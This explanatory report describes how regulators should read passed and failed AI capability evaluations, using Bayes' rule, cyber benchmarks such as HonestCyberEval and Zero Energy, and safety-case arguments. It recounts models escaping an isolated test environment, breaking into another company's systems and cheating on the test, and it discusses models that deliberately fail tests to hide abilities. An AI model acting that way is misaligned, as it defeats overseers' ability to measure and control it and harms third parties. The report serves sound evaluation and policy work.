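# What failed and passed AI capability evaluations tell regulators about risk

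## What capability evaluations measure and why regulators use them

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers use these evaluations to track progress in ordinary skills like mathematics and programming. Governments care most about evaluations of skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone work with dangerous viruses. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or test it further. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual definition, which covers what AI systems can and cannot do but not their effects once people use them in the real world.

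### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a large computer program trained on vast amounts of text, and often images, until it can answer questions, write software and work through problems. On its own, a model only produces output. An agent is a model that also has tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or runs out of time or money.

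In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, published the results of a capability evaluation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network used as a target for practice attacks. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems, and it had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research division. AISI did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

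Many evaluations are much simpler than this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a common scoring rule. For example, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions, and the best models answer roughly 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

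Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which is different from what it tends to do unprompted or what its developer allows it to do. Public models have safeguards, including training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests, so testers measuring capability try to remove or bypass them. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Developers also give US government testers versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

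Testers then try to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts, computing time or further training, a process called elicitation. They can rarely be sure they have reached the model's limit. AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

When the real task is too dangerous to run, testers use a proxy task, a safe one that draws on the same skills. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before February 2025, stressed that experts have to check whether the proxy is a good one.

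### Passing and failing

A model passes a capability evaluation if it does the task and fails if it cannot. If the task is to break into a network, a fail is therefore reassuring and a pass is a possible warning.

In everyday talk, "passing a safety test" means being found safe, but a model can pass a capability evaluation by doing something dangerous. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing with the US government's crash tests for cars. A car does well in a crash test by protecting the dummies inside it, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra did well on Zero Energy by taking over the company's research systems. Anyone who reads that a model "failed its evaluation" needs to know which sort of test it was, because the phrase could mean either that the model was too weak to attack a network or that its safeguards failed to stop it when someone asked it to attack one.

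A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to attack it, so a refusal does not count as failing a capability evaluation. Even a model that does fail has not been shown to be safe. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

### The chain from capability to harm

Suppose the worry is that a criminal will use a model to attack a hospital's computers. For that to end in harm, several things have to happen:

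1. The model can do a step that the attack requires.
2. Someone has access to the model and intends to misuse it.
3. The model's safeguards do not stop that person.
4. The remaining steps of the attack succeed, with or without the model's help.
5. Damage follows.

A capability evaluation gives evidence about the first of these and is silent on the other four. A little probability shows why that still makes it useful. Write C for the capability and H for harm by this particular route. Since the route requires the capability,

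P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C),

where P(H | C) is the probability of harm if the model does have the capability. It follows that P(H) can never be larger than P(C). If good testing brings the probability that the model has the capability down to 1%, the risk by this route is at most 1%, however poor the safeguards and however determined the criminal. But if testing shows that the model certainly has the capability, all that is left is P(H) = P(H | C), which could be almost anything. It depends on the criminal, the safeguards and the hospital.

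The bound covers only the route in question. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help a model could give in another. It therefore maps pathways to harm before it designs tests. It wrote that testers cannot turn results into assessments of risk without that work.

Zero Energy shows that risk can depend on much more than capability. The safeguards were off, and the network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The goal was narrow, and nobody tried to steal or destroy anything afterwards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security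 team. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and urges organisations to close off attack routes now. The obstacles between capability and harm reduce risk only where somebody maintains them.

The obstacles to causing harm depend on the kind of harm and on who is attempting it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno explains that an attacker already has some of the necessary money, expertise, equipment and access. A model may supply some of what is missing, and the danger depends on whether the attacker then has enough to cause the harm. What the model adds beyond the attacker's other means is called uplift. In one biology study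 that Musheno cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot establish what current models would add, but it shows that success in writing a protocol does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work.

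Computer attacks face fewer physical obstacles, and a model can sometimes cover several links in the chain by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The chain above describes misuse by a person, but no criminal had asked the models to do this. Where an agent may take harmful steps on its own initiative, the link about access and intent no longer offers the same protection. CSIS treats the episode as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend).

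### Who acts on the results

Regulators use capability tests despite this gap, largely because they can examine a model's abilities before its release. AISI also tests safeguards, but nobody can observe in advance who will try to misuse a model or how well their targets will defend themselves.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and keeps these powers for cases where those are not enough. In Britain,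 AISI tests models before launch, and the NCSC turns findings such as those from Zero Energy into advice for organisations that might be attacked.

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for designating "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch its mistakes.

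The US government has also acted without any such test, using export control law in June 2026 against an Anthropic model that was already on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for lacking formal testing and an agreed threshold.

Developers also run evaluations, and they make the first decision about release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. Mythos belonged to a new class of models that were exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

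### Screening and graded evaluations

Testing everything as thoroughly as Zero Energy would be slow and expensive, so evaluators have looked for cheaper ways to start. AISI described a three-tier scheme in *Early lessons*. Automated tests that take a few days come first. Worrying or surprising results lead to closer manual testing, and the most serious cases go to expert teams for several weeks. AISI did not settle how far a lighter test can substitute for a more thorough one, and warned that the lighter test could miss something.

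In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy paper in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem from a legal perspective, asking how much testing the EU may fairly demand of a developer. Several of them work at the AI Office, and others at the Commission's research centre, universities and testing organisations. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the collaboration grew out of a workshop that the AI Office organised in April 2025, and the authors speak for themselves, not for the Commission.

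The paper's central distinction is between two kinds of test with different uses. A screening evaluation is a cheap, simplified test that gives the model a lot of help to show whether closer testing is worthwhile. The second kind, which has no fixed name in the paper but could be called a "graded evaluation", uses separate steps, levels of help or levels of difficulty to measure how capable the model is, rather than giving only a yes or no.

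One paper compares three benchmarks for a scenario in which a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the screening evaluation, points the model to segments of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws, help that no real attacker could count on. A fail is informative, because a model that "convincingly and unambiguously" fails at the simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, but a pass is only a weak sign of risk. BountyBench is closer to the way security professionals work and spreads its tasks across the stages of an attack. This allows a gradual assessment and lets evaluators distinguish different modes of failure, but they must set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied collection of flaws, so it matches the scenario most closely and gives the strongest statistical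 evidence, but it appears to be the most expensive to run.

These labels depend partly on how evaluators run each benchmark. The paper treats a benchmark as a method with many possible versions, such as ones with more samples or better scaffolding. Each version has its own cost and its own informational value, which is how much a regulator can learn from its result about the risk in question. All three benchmarks also leave out whole types of attack, such as breaking encryption.

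The comparison is a matter of expert judgement. Mougan and colleagues offer it as a simplified illustration, without supporting scores or running costs, and one of them, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval. The reasoning about simplified tasks does not depend on any of this. But the paper does not quantify how informative a fail is or how weak a sign a pass is, and it lists measuring informational value among the open problems.

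## How much a pass or a fail should change an estimate of risk

A regulator usually has some evidence about a model's risk before anyone tests it. The model's training data, the techniques behind it and the scale of its release all make danger more or less likely, and Mougan and colleagues suggest starting from such indicators where no earlier estimate exists. A test result should then raise or lower the estimate, though their paper doesn't say by how much. A regulator can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

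### Odds before and after a test

Call a model dangerous if it could substantially help someone cause a particular harm, and harmless if it could not. Real models fall somewhere in between, but two groups are enough to show how the calculation works. For any test result, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

P(dangerous | result) = P(dangerous) × P(result | dangerous) / P(result)

P(harmless | result) = P(harmless) × P(result | harmless) / P(result)

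Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(result) and leaves

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The odds that a model is dangerous are the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The likelihood ratio is P(result | dangerous) / P(result | harmless), or how many times as probable the result is for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

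Suppose 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a screening evaluation. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose also that the regulator starts with a 10% estimate that a particular model is dangerous.

If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 2% / 40% = 0.05, and the odds drop from 0.11 to 0.0056, a probability of about 0.6%. If the model passes, the ratio is 98% / 60% = 1.63, and the odds rise to 0.18, a probability of only about 15%.

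Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 98 of the dangerous models and 540 of the harmless ones pass the test. Most of the models that pass are then harmless, and only 2 of the 362 that fail are dangerous.

Emergency doctors use a blood test with almost the same properties. It measures D-dimer, a substance the body produces when it breaks down blood clots. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) reports that the most sensitive versions detect about 99% of clots, but 60% to 65% of patients without a clot also test positive. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 for a negative result and 1.6 for a positive one. Doctors therefore follow a positive result with a scan rather than treating it as a diagnosis. After a negative result, they can rule out a clot in the lungs without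 a scan, provided the patient's symptoms did not already make a clot likely.

Doctors can also check this reasoning against what later happens to their patients. In one study that Righini and colleagues review, doctors left 1,421 patients untreated after a negative result at the usual cutoff, and only one of them had a clot in the following three months. AI evaluators have no comparable record of which models were dangerous and what harm each one caused.

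### The asymmetry depends on the test

Whether a fail is more informative than a pass depends partly on how hard the evaluation is. A fail on the screen above is informative because the screen is easy. A dangerous model almost never fails it, so a fail is strong evidence that the model is not dangerous.

The next example is a hard, realistic test, such as a long attack on a well-defended network with no hints. One mistake can ruin the whole attempt, so only half of the dangerous models pass, and only 2% of the harmless ones do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 50% / 2% = 25 and raises the 10% estimate to about 74%. A fail has a ratio of 50% / 98% = 0.51 and lowers the estimate only to about 5%. A regulator who treated that fail like a fail on the screen would understate the risk almost tenfold.

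The starting estimate matters as much as the test:

| Probability of danger before the test | After failing the easy screen | After passing the easy screen | After failing the hard test | After passing the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 15% | 5% | 74% |
| 50% | 5% | 62% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 31% | 94% | 82% | 99.6% |

A regulator who was already 90% sure that a model was dangerous should still put the probability at 31% after it fails the easy screen. For the same reason, doctors don't use the D-dimer test on patients who very probably have a clot. The risk that remains after a negative result also depends on the setting. Righini and colleagues report that after a negative result on one version of the test, 0.47% of patients in primary care had a clot within three months, compared with 1.7% of patients in hospitals or nursing homes, where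 clots are more common.

The estimate before a test must equal the average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise the regulator could change the estimate without running the test. The less common result therefore always moves the estimate by more points. On the easy screen, which 64% of models pass, a pass raises the estimate by about 5 percentage points and a fail lowers it by about 9. On the hard test, which 7% pass, a pass raises it by about 64 points and a fail lowers it by about 5.

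Political scientists have names for these kinds of evidence in process tracing, a method for working out what caused a single event, such as a government's decision to stay out of a war. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British higher education charity, credits Van Evera with distinguishing four kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to stay in contention, but passing does little to confirm it. The easy screen is a hoop test for the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. The hard test is closer to a "smoking gun", which strongly supports a hypothesis if found but does little to weaken it if not. A "doubly decisive" test strongly supports a hypothesis that passes and strongly undermines one that fails, while a "straw in the wind" provides only weak evidence either way.

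TASO also repeats Bennett and Checkel's example of feeling for change in a pocket. Someone who finds no coins there has good evidence that there are none, because coins in a pocket are hard to miss. Someone who glances around a cluttered house and sees no coins learns very little. Likewise, how strongly a fail suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it was there.

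A real AI test can be a straw in the wind, meaning that neither a pass nor a fail should change an estimate of risk much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an evaluation that asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by DNA synthesis companies. Anthropic plans to drop the test, and warns that its automatic scoring may reject some workable designs and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. Both kinds of error move the likelihood ratios for a pass and a fail towards 1.

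Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that the strength of the evidence also depends on the test in red-teaming, where testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Red-teaming tests a model's behaviour and safeguards as well as its ability, but the arithmetic is the same. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that produces harmful output half as often, using 520 prompts. If the unsafe model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a run with no harmful output has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and a run with exactly one has a ratio of 1.54, so the single harmful output is stronger evidence. If the unsafe model gives harmful output once in 100 prompts, a run with no harmful output is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.07.

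In that last comparison, the run with a single harmful output also has a ratio below 1, at about 0.15. At a rate of one in 100, an unsafe model would have produced about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring. Both results are therefore reassuring, and the comparison doesn't show a clean run outweighing a warning. It does show why a regulator has to judge a result by how probable it is under each hypothesis, rather than by how alarming it looks.

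### When every model passes

A test can lose most of its value without any change to its questions if nearly all models come to pass it, which is called saturation. Suppose that models improve until 99.9% of the dangerous ones and 98% of the harmless ones pass the easy screen. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 1.63 to 1.02, so a pass now moves a 10% estimate only to 10.2%. A fail would still be as reassuring as before, with a ratio of 0.05, but fewer than 2% of models would fail.

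A positive D-dimer test also becomes weaker evidence of a blood clot as patients get older, because many other conditions of old age raise D-dimer levels. In *Accuracy of D-Dimers to Rule Out Venous Thromboembolism Events across Age Categories*, a study of 1,004 patients, the test was negative for 83.5% of clot-free patients under 30 but only 7.3% of those over 90. A positive result in a very old patient therefore barely raises the estimated chance of a clot, even though the test caught all four clots in that age group.

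*Interpreting Near-Threshold Age-Adjusted D-Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department*, a study of 979 patients, measured likelihood ratios for a test that was positive for almost everyone at the standard cutoff. At that cutoff, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and a negative result had one of 0.15. Because there were few negative results to estimate from, the 95% confidence interval for the negative ratio ran from below 0.01 to 0.57, so a negative result could have been excellent or quite poor evidence against an embolism.

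Anthropic classed the result of an evaluation of influence campaigns as inconclusive, even though the model scored high. The company gave a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training a simulated set of social media platforms and told it to run deceptive political campaigns over several weeks. The model's median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier of manipulation risk. But the scores were at or near the maximum, so the test no longer clearly separated models above the threshold from those below it. The targets were also simulated users, who may not react as real people would.

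Those are good reasons to give the pass a likelihood ratio close to 1, but such a ratio leaves the earlier estimate of risk roughly unchanged. That estimate should not be especially low here. The previous Mythos model scored 24.0 and 23.5 on the same scenarios, so the test could still detect a large improvement between generations, even if it could not show whether the new model had crossed the threshold.

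A test can also be too hard to be useful. Mougan and colleagues group tests that are too difficult to register progress with saturated ones because both yield little information. If even dangerous models nearly always fail a test, a fail has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the estimate of risk.

Kaur makes the same point about attack success rates, the figure that red-teamers usually report. If a method draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of acceptable ones, its result gives no evidence of whether a model is unsafe. Regulators need both percentages, and Kaur notes that the one for acceptable models is harder to estimate.

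### Two tests with the same flaw

Suppose one fail lowers the estimate from 10% to 0.6%. If a model also fails a similar screen, the regulator can multiply the ratios for the two fails only if the tests are independent within each group, meaning that once the regulator knows whether a model is dangerous, the result of one test gives no further clue about the other. Multiplying gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which would lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.03%, or one in 3,600.

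The general rule is

ratio for both results = ratio for the first × P(second result | first result, dangerous) / P(second result | first result, harmless).

The 2% of dangerous models that fail the first screen might all fail because the testers' software mishandles their commands. If so, and if the second screen runs on the same software, they will all fail again, so P(second fail | first fail, dangerous) is 1. The corresponding probability for harmless models can't be more than 1, so the second fail has a ratio of at least 1 and adds no reassurance. The estimate should stay at 0.6% or higher, and a regulator who multiplied the ratios would get one about twenty times too low.

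Passes can share a flaw too. If a model's training data contained the solutions to two benchmarks, passing the second adds little evidence of capability beyond passing the first. The same problem arises within a single benchmark when many of its questions are variations on a few templates.

The shared flaw may also lie in the model. Kaur considers a model that works out that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all its tests, such as pretending to be weak. Because evaluators see its abilities only through that strategy, their combined results can't carry more information about the danger than the strategy does, however many tests they run. If a dangerous model pretends perfectly, a hundred fails provide no more evidence about the danger than one.

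Some researchers handle such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that influence it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such networks to estimate expected annual losses from attacks. Its ransomware model uses as evidence results from BountyBench and from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found that many developers' risk thresholds rely on capability benchmarks alone and are only weakly connected to empirical evidence. To build a network, researchers must state which results they think have a common cause. They still have to supply the probabilities themselves, and a flaw that nobody thought to include will still lead to overconfidence.

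### Lower bounds and informative fails

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. A model that passes a test can do the task, but one that fails might succeed later with a better prompt, better tools or some extra training. This argument appears to contradict the idea that a fail is informative.

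On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw, which might have looked like a convincing fail. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart think success is the informative result, while Mougan and colleagues say failure is. Both can be right because they are asking different questions.

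Barnett and Thiergart ask whether a model can do a given task, so in Bayes' rule "can do the task" and "cannot do the task" replace "dangerous" and "harmless". A model that cannot do the task almost always fails, short of cheating or a lucky guess. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore very large, and the ratio of a fail is roughly P(fail | can do the task), which is the rate of false failures. Barnett and Thiergart complain that nobody has a principled way to determine that rate.

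Mougan and colleagues ask whether a model is a risk. Many harmless models can do a simplified task, so being able to do it is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, even when the ability is certain. Barnett and Thiergart would probably not object, since they say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

The main disagreement is over what a fail shows. A regulator who infers low risk from a failed screen assumes that the model really cannot do the simplified task, and that a model that cannot do the simplified task cannot do the real one either. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the first assumption. They also question how well test tasks represent real ones, where a model might find an approach that the evaluators never tested.

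The worked example assumed that only 2% of dangerous models fail the screen. If poor elicitation raised that to 20%, a fail would lower a 10% estimate of risk to about 5% instead of 0.6%. At 40%, dangerous models would fail as often as harmless ones, and a fail would not change the estimate. Mougan and colleagues limit their claim to convincing and unambiguous fails, but the argument depends mostly on that condition.

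A formal model of testing has room for both views. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. They assume that a model never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the true level is T, the probability that the tests detect nothing above some lower level L is

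P(nothing detected above L) = exp(−S),

where S is the sensitivity of the tests added up over the whole stretch from L to T. If there are no tests in that stretch, S is 0 and the probability is 1, so evaluators are certain to underestimate the danger. This is Barnett and Thiergart's worry in its purest form. But if S is 3.9, the probability is about 2%, the same as the false failure rate in the worked screen, and finding nothing becomes strong evidence that the model is not at level T. The lower bound and the informative fail come out of one formula, with different values of S.

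Whether anyone can know S depends on the kind of risk. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. In principle, these advantages could justify assuming a low false failure rate, although Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short. The advantages largely disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, and they may not hold against a well-funded state.

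The case study by Mougan and colleagues concerns this kind of risk, a malicious person using a model to attack software. Their reasoning is sound there if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart are too pessimistic if they mean that a fail can never be strong evidence in such a case. A regulator can act on a low probability without proof of an upper bound.

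Their argument is stronger for a model that might act harmfully on its own. Such a model could use abilities that no human evaluator managed to draw out, and it could fail on purpose. If dangerous models of this kind failed deliberately more often than harmless ones failed from lack of ability, the likelihood ratio of a fail would be above 1, and the fail would be a reason for slightly more concern.

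## Why failing a simplified test is reassuring

In the worked example, failing the easy screen was strong evidence of low risk because only 2% of dangerous models failed it. Without a record of which models were dangerous, evaluators have to justify such a low figure by comparing the test with the real task. A simplified test removes obstacles that the real task contains, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to succeed at the real task.

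### From an easier task to a harder one

Suppose an attacker wants a model to break into a server through an unknown flaw in its software. The model has to find the faulty file among hundreds, write an input that sets off the flaw, and turn the resulting error into control of the machine. A tester can simplify this by telling the model which file to look at and stopping as soon as the error occurs, which leaves only the middle step. If every successful attack includes that step, then

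P(attack succeeds) = P(middle step succeeds) × P(the rest succeeds | middle step succeeds),

so the attack can't be more likely to succeed than the middle step alone.

If the model manages the middle step of an attack, causing an error, in 5% of attempts, a regulator knows that at most 5% of attacks will succeed, without testing the other steps. If the model also finds the right file 20% of the time and gains control after 10% of the errors it causes, the success rate for the whole attack is 20% × 5% × 10% = 0.1%.

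If a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who aims it at 1,000 programs has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A low but steady success rate is therefore not the convincing fail that Mougan and colleagues require.

### HonestCyberEval

Mougan and colleagues use the benchmark from *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) as their example of a screening evaluation. It runs on a copy of Nginx, a widely used web server program. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had planted 14 flaws in the copy. All 14 are memory errors, in which the program either writes past the end of a block of memory or uses a block it has already released. The organisers had published the flaws only recently, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

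For each flaw, the model receives the source files that contain it, the name of the error to trigger, and the code of the test harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the server. Ristea and Mavroudis first repair the other 13 flaws so that they can't distract the model. The model then writes an input, such as a web request. The harness runs it, and a tool called AddressSanitizer reports any memory error. Within a run, the model sees the output of each failed attempt and criticises that attempt before trying again. It passes the task if it triggers the expected error once in up to 15 attempts, split into three runs of up to five.

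A real attacker gets none of these hints and has more to do after finding an input that makes a server misuse its memory, because that input may only crash the server.

These are the scores of models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Flaws triggered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 |
| o3-mini | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions) | 6 and 7 |
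| GPT-4o (two versions) | 5 and 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| o1-mini | 1 |

Only o1-mini's score here looks like a convincing fail. A regulator in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that o1-mini, working alone, was very unlikely to discover and exploit new memory errors in a program like Nginx, since it could rarely trigger such errors even when told where they were. That conclusion would not have extended to the rest of its family. OpenAI released o1-preview the same day, and it triggered 13 of the flaws. A careful regulator would also have checked that o1-mini's failures were genuine, because it scored below the older GPT-4o.

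GPT-4o's score of 5 out of 14 would have been much less reassuring. An attacker needs only one flaw, and a model that can trigger a third of the flaws it is shown can already do most of the middle step. To be reassured, a regulator would have needed another test showing that the model fails at the steps HonestCyberEval leaves out.

The benchmark is also harder than a real attack in some respects. The models could submit inputs and read the results, but they had no debugger and no tool for searching the rest of the code. An attacker could supply both, and similar tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance in the Naptime project. The prompt also instructed models to avoid overly long inputs, although one of the 14 flaws required a web address of more than 2,000 characters. If a test withholds help that an attacker would have, a model that fails it might still succeed at the real task,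 even if the test gives the model a lot of help in other ways. Regulators who receive a low score should therefore ask what help the testers withheld as well as what help they provided.

### When the harm does not need the tested skill

The formula above assumed that every successful attack includes the tested step. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this condition more generally: success at a proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If the dangerous task can be done another way, a model can fail the proxy and still cause the harm.

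OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a small example from ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. In one task, GPT-6 Astra received a description of a flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that to run its own code on the target. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model could exploit the first flaw would have reported a fail, even though the model had reached the attacker's goal.

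HonestCyberEval has the same weakness, even in the narrow scenario of a criminal attacking open-source software. A mistake in a login check that lets anybody in causes no memory error, so AddressSanitizer would never report it. A model that is very bad with memory errors might still be good at finding mistakes like that. In a broader scenario, such as an attack on a hospital by any means, the attacker may not need a software flaw, because a stolen password would be enough.

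The earlier arithmetic can show how much this matters. A fail on the easy screen lowered a 10% estimate of danger to 0.6%. Suppose that one in ten dangerous models can cause the harm without the tested skill, and that these models fail the screen as often as harmless ones do, which is 40% of the time. The share of all dangerous models that fail is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%,

and a fail lowers the estimate only to 1.6%. If half of the dangerous models have another route, the estimate after a fail is 5.5%. Better elicitation would not help here, since these models really do lack the skill that the screen tests.

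For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify the assumption if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. This is demanding but may be achievable for cyberattacks, because criminals have attacked computers for decades and security experts know most of their methods. Evaluators can test several routes and argue that an attacker using the model would have to take one of them.

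Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption for a model acting on its own, because such a model might cause harm even if it can't do any task on the evaluators' list.

A general skill makes a better proxy here than a specialised one. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers evaluate a model's ability to plan. Almost any harmful scheme of a model's own would take some planning, so a model that plans badly is unlikely to carry out even a scheme that nobody foresaw. This would have been a good argument for the models of 2023, but it is of little use for an agent like GPT-6.2 Astra, which can spend 15 hours working its way through a company's network.

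### Inability arguments

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to AI and compare a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, doesn't steal, or is an infant. An inability argument is that the model, like the infant, is too weak to cause the harm even with every restriction removed.

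In outline, the argument needs six claims:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of the attacker, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those plans.
3. The model cannot do the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.
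6. The red team is good enough at finding plans compared with real attackers and with the model.

A failed capability evaluation is direct evidence only for the third claim. If each of the six claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. A model can be harmless even if one of the claims is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

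*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what such an argument would look like for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down by scenario, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

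The proxy tasks for this scenario are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The developer must show that the model can't raise the person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. To know what score would indicate such an improvement, someone has to measure or estimate how well people at both levels do on the exercises without the model.

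In the template, Goemans and colleagues also reason from easier to harder when choosing which attack scenarios to test. They recommend testing the least sophisticated attacks that could do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with more advanced ones. This is plausible for a model that is weak at everything, but less so for one with the uneven abilities that AISI observed. An expert could also benefit from partial help that wouldn't be enough for a beginner.

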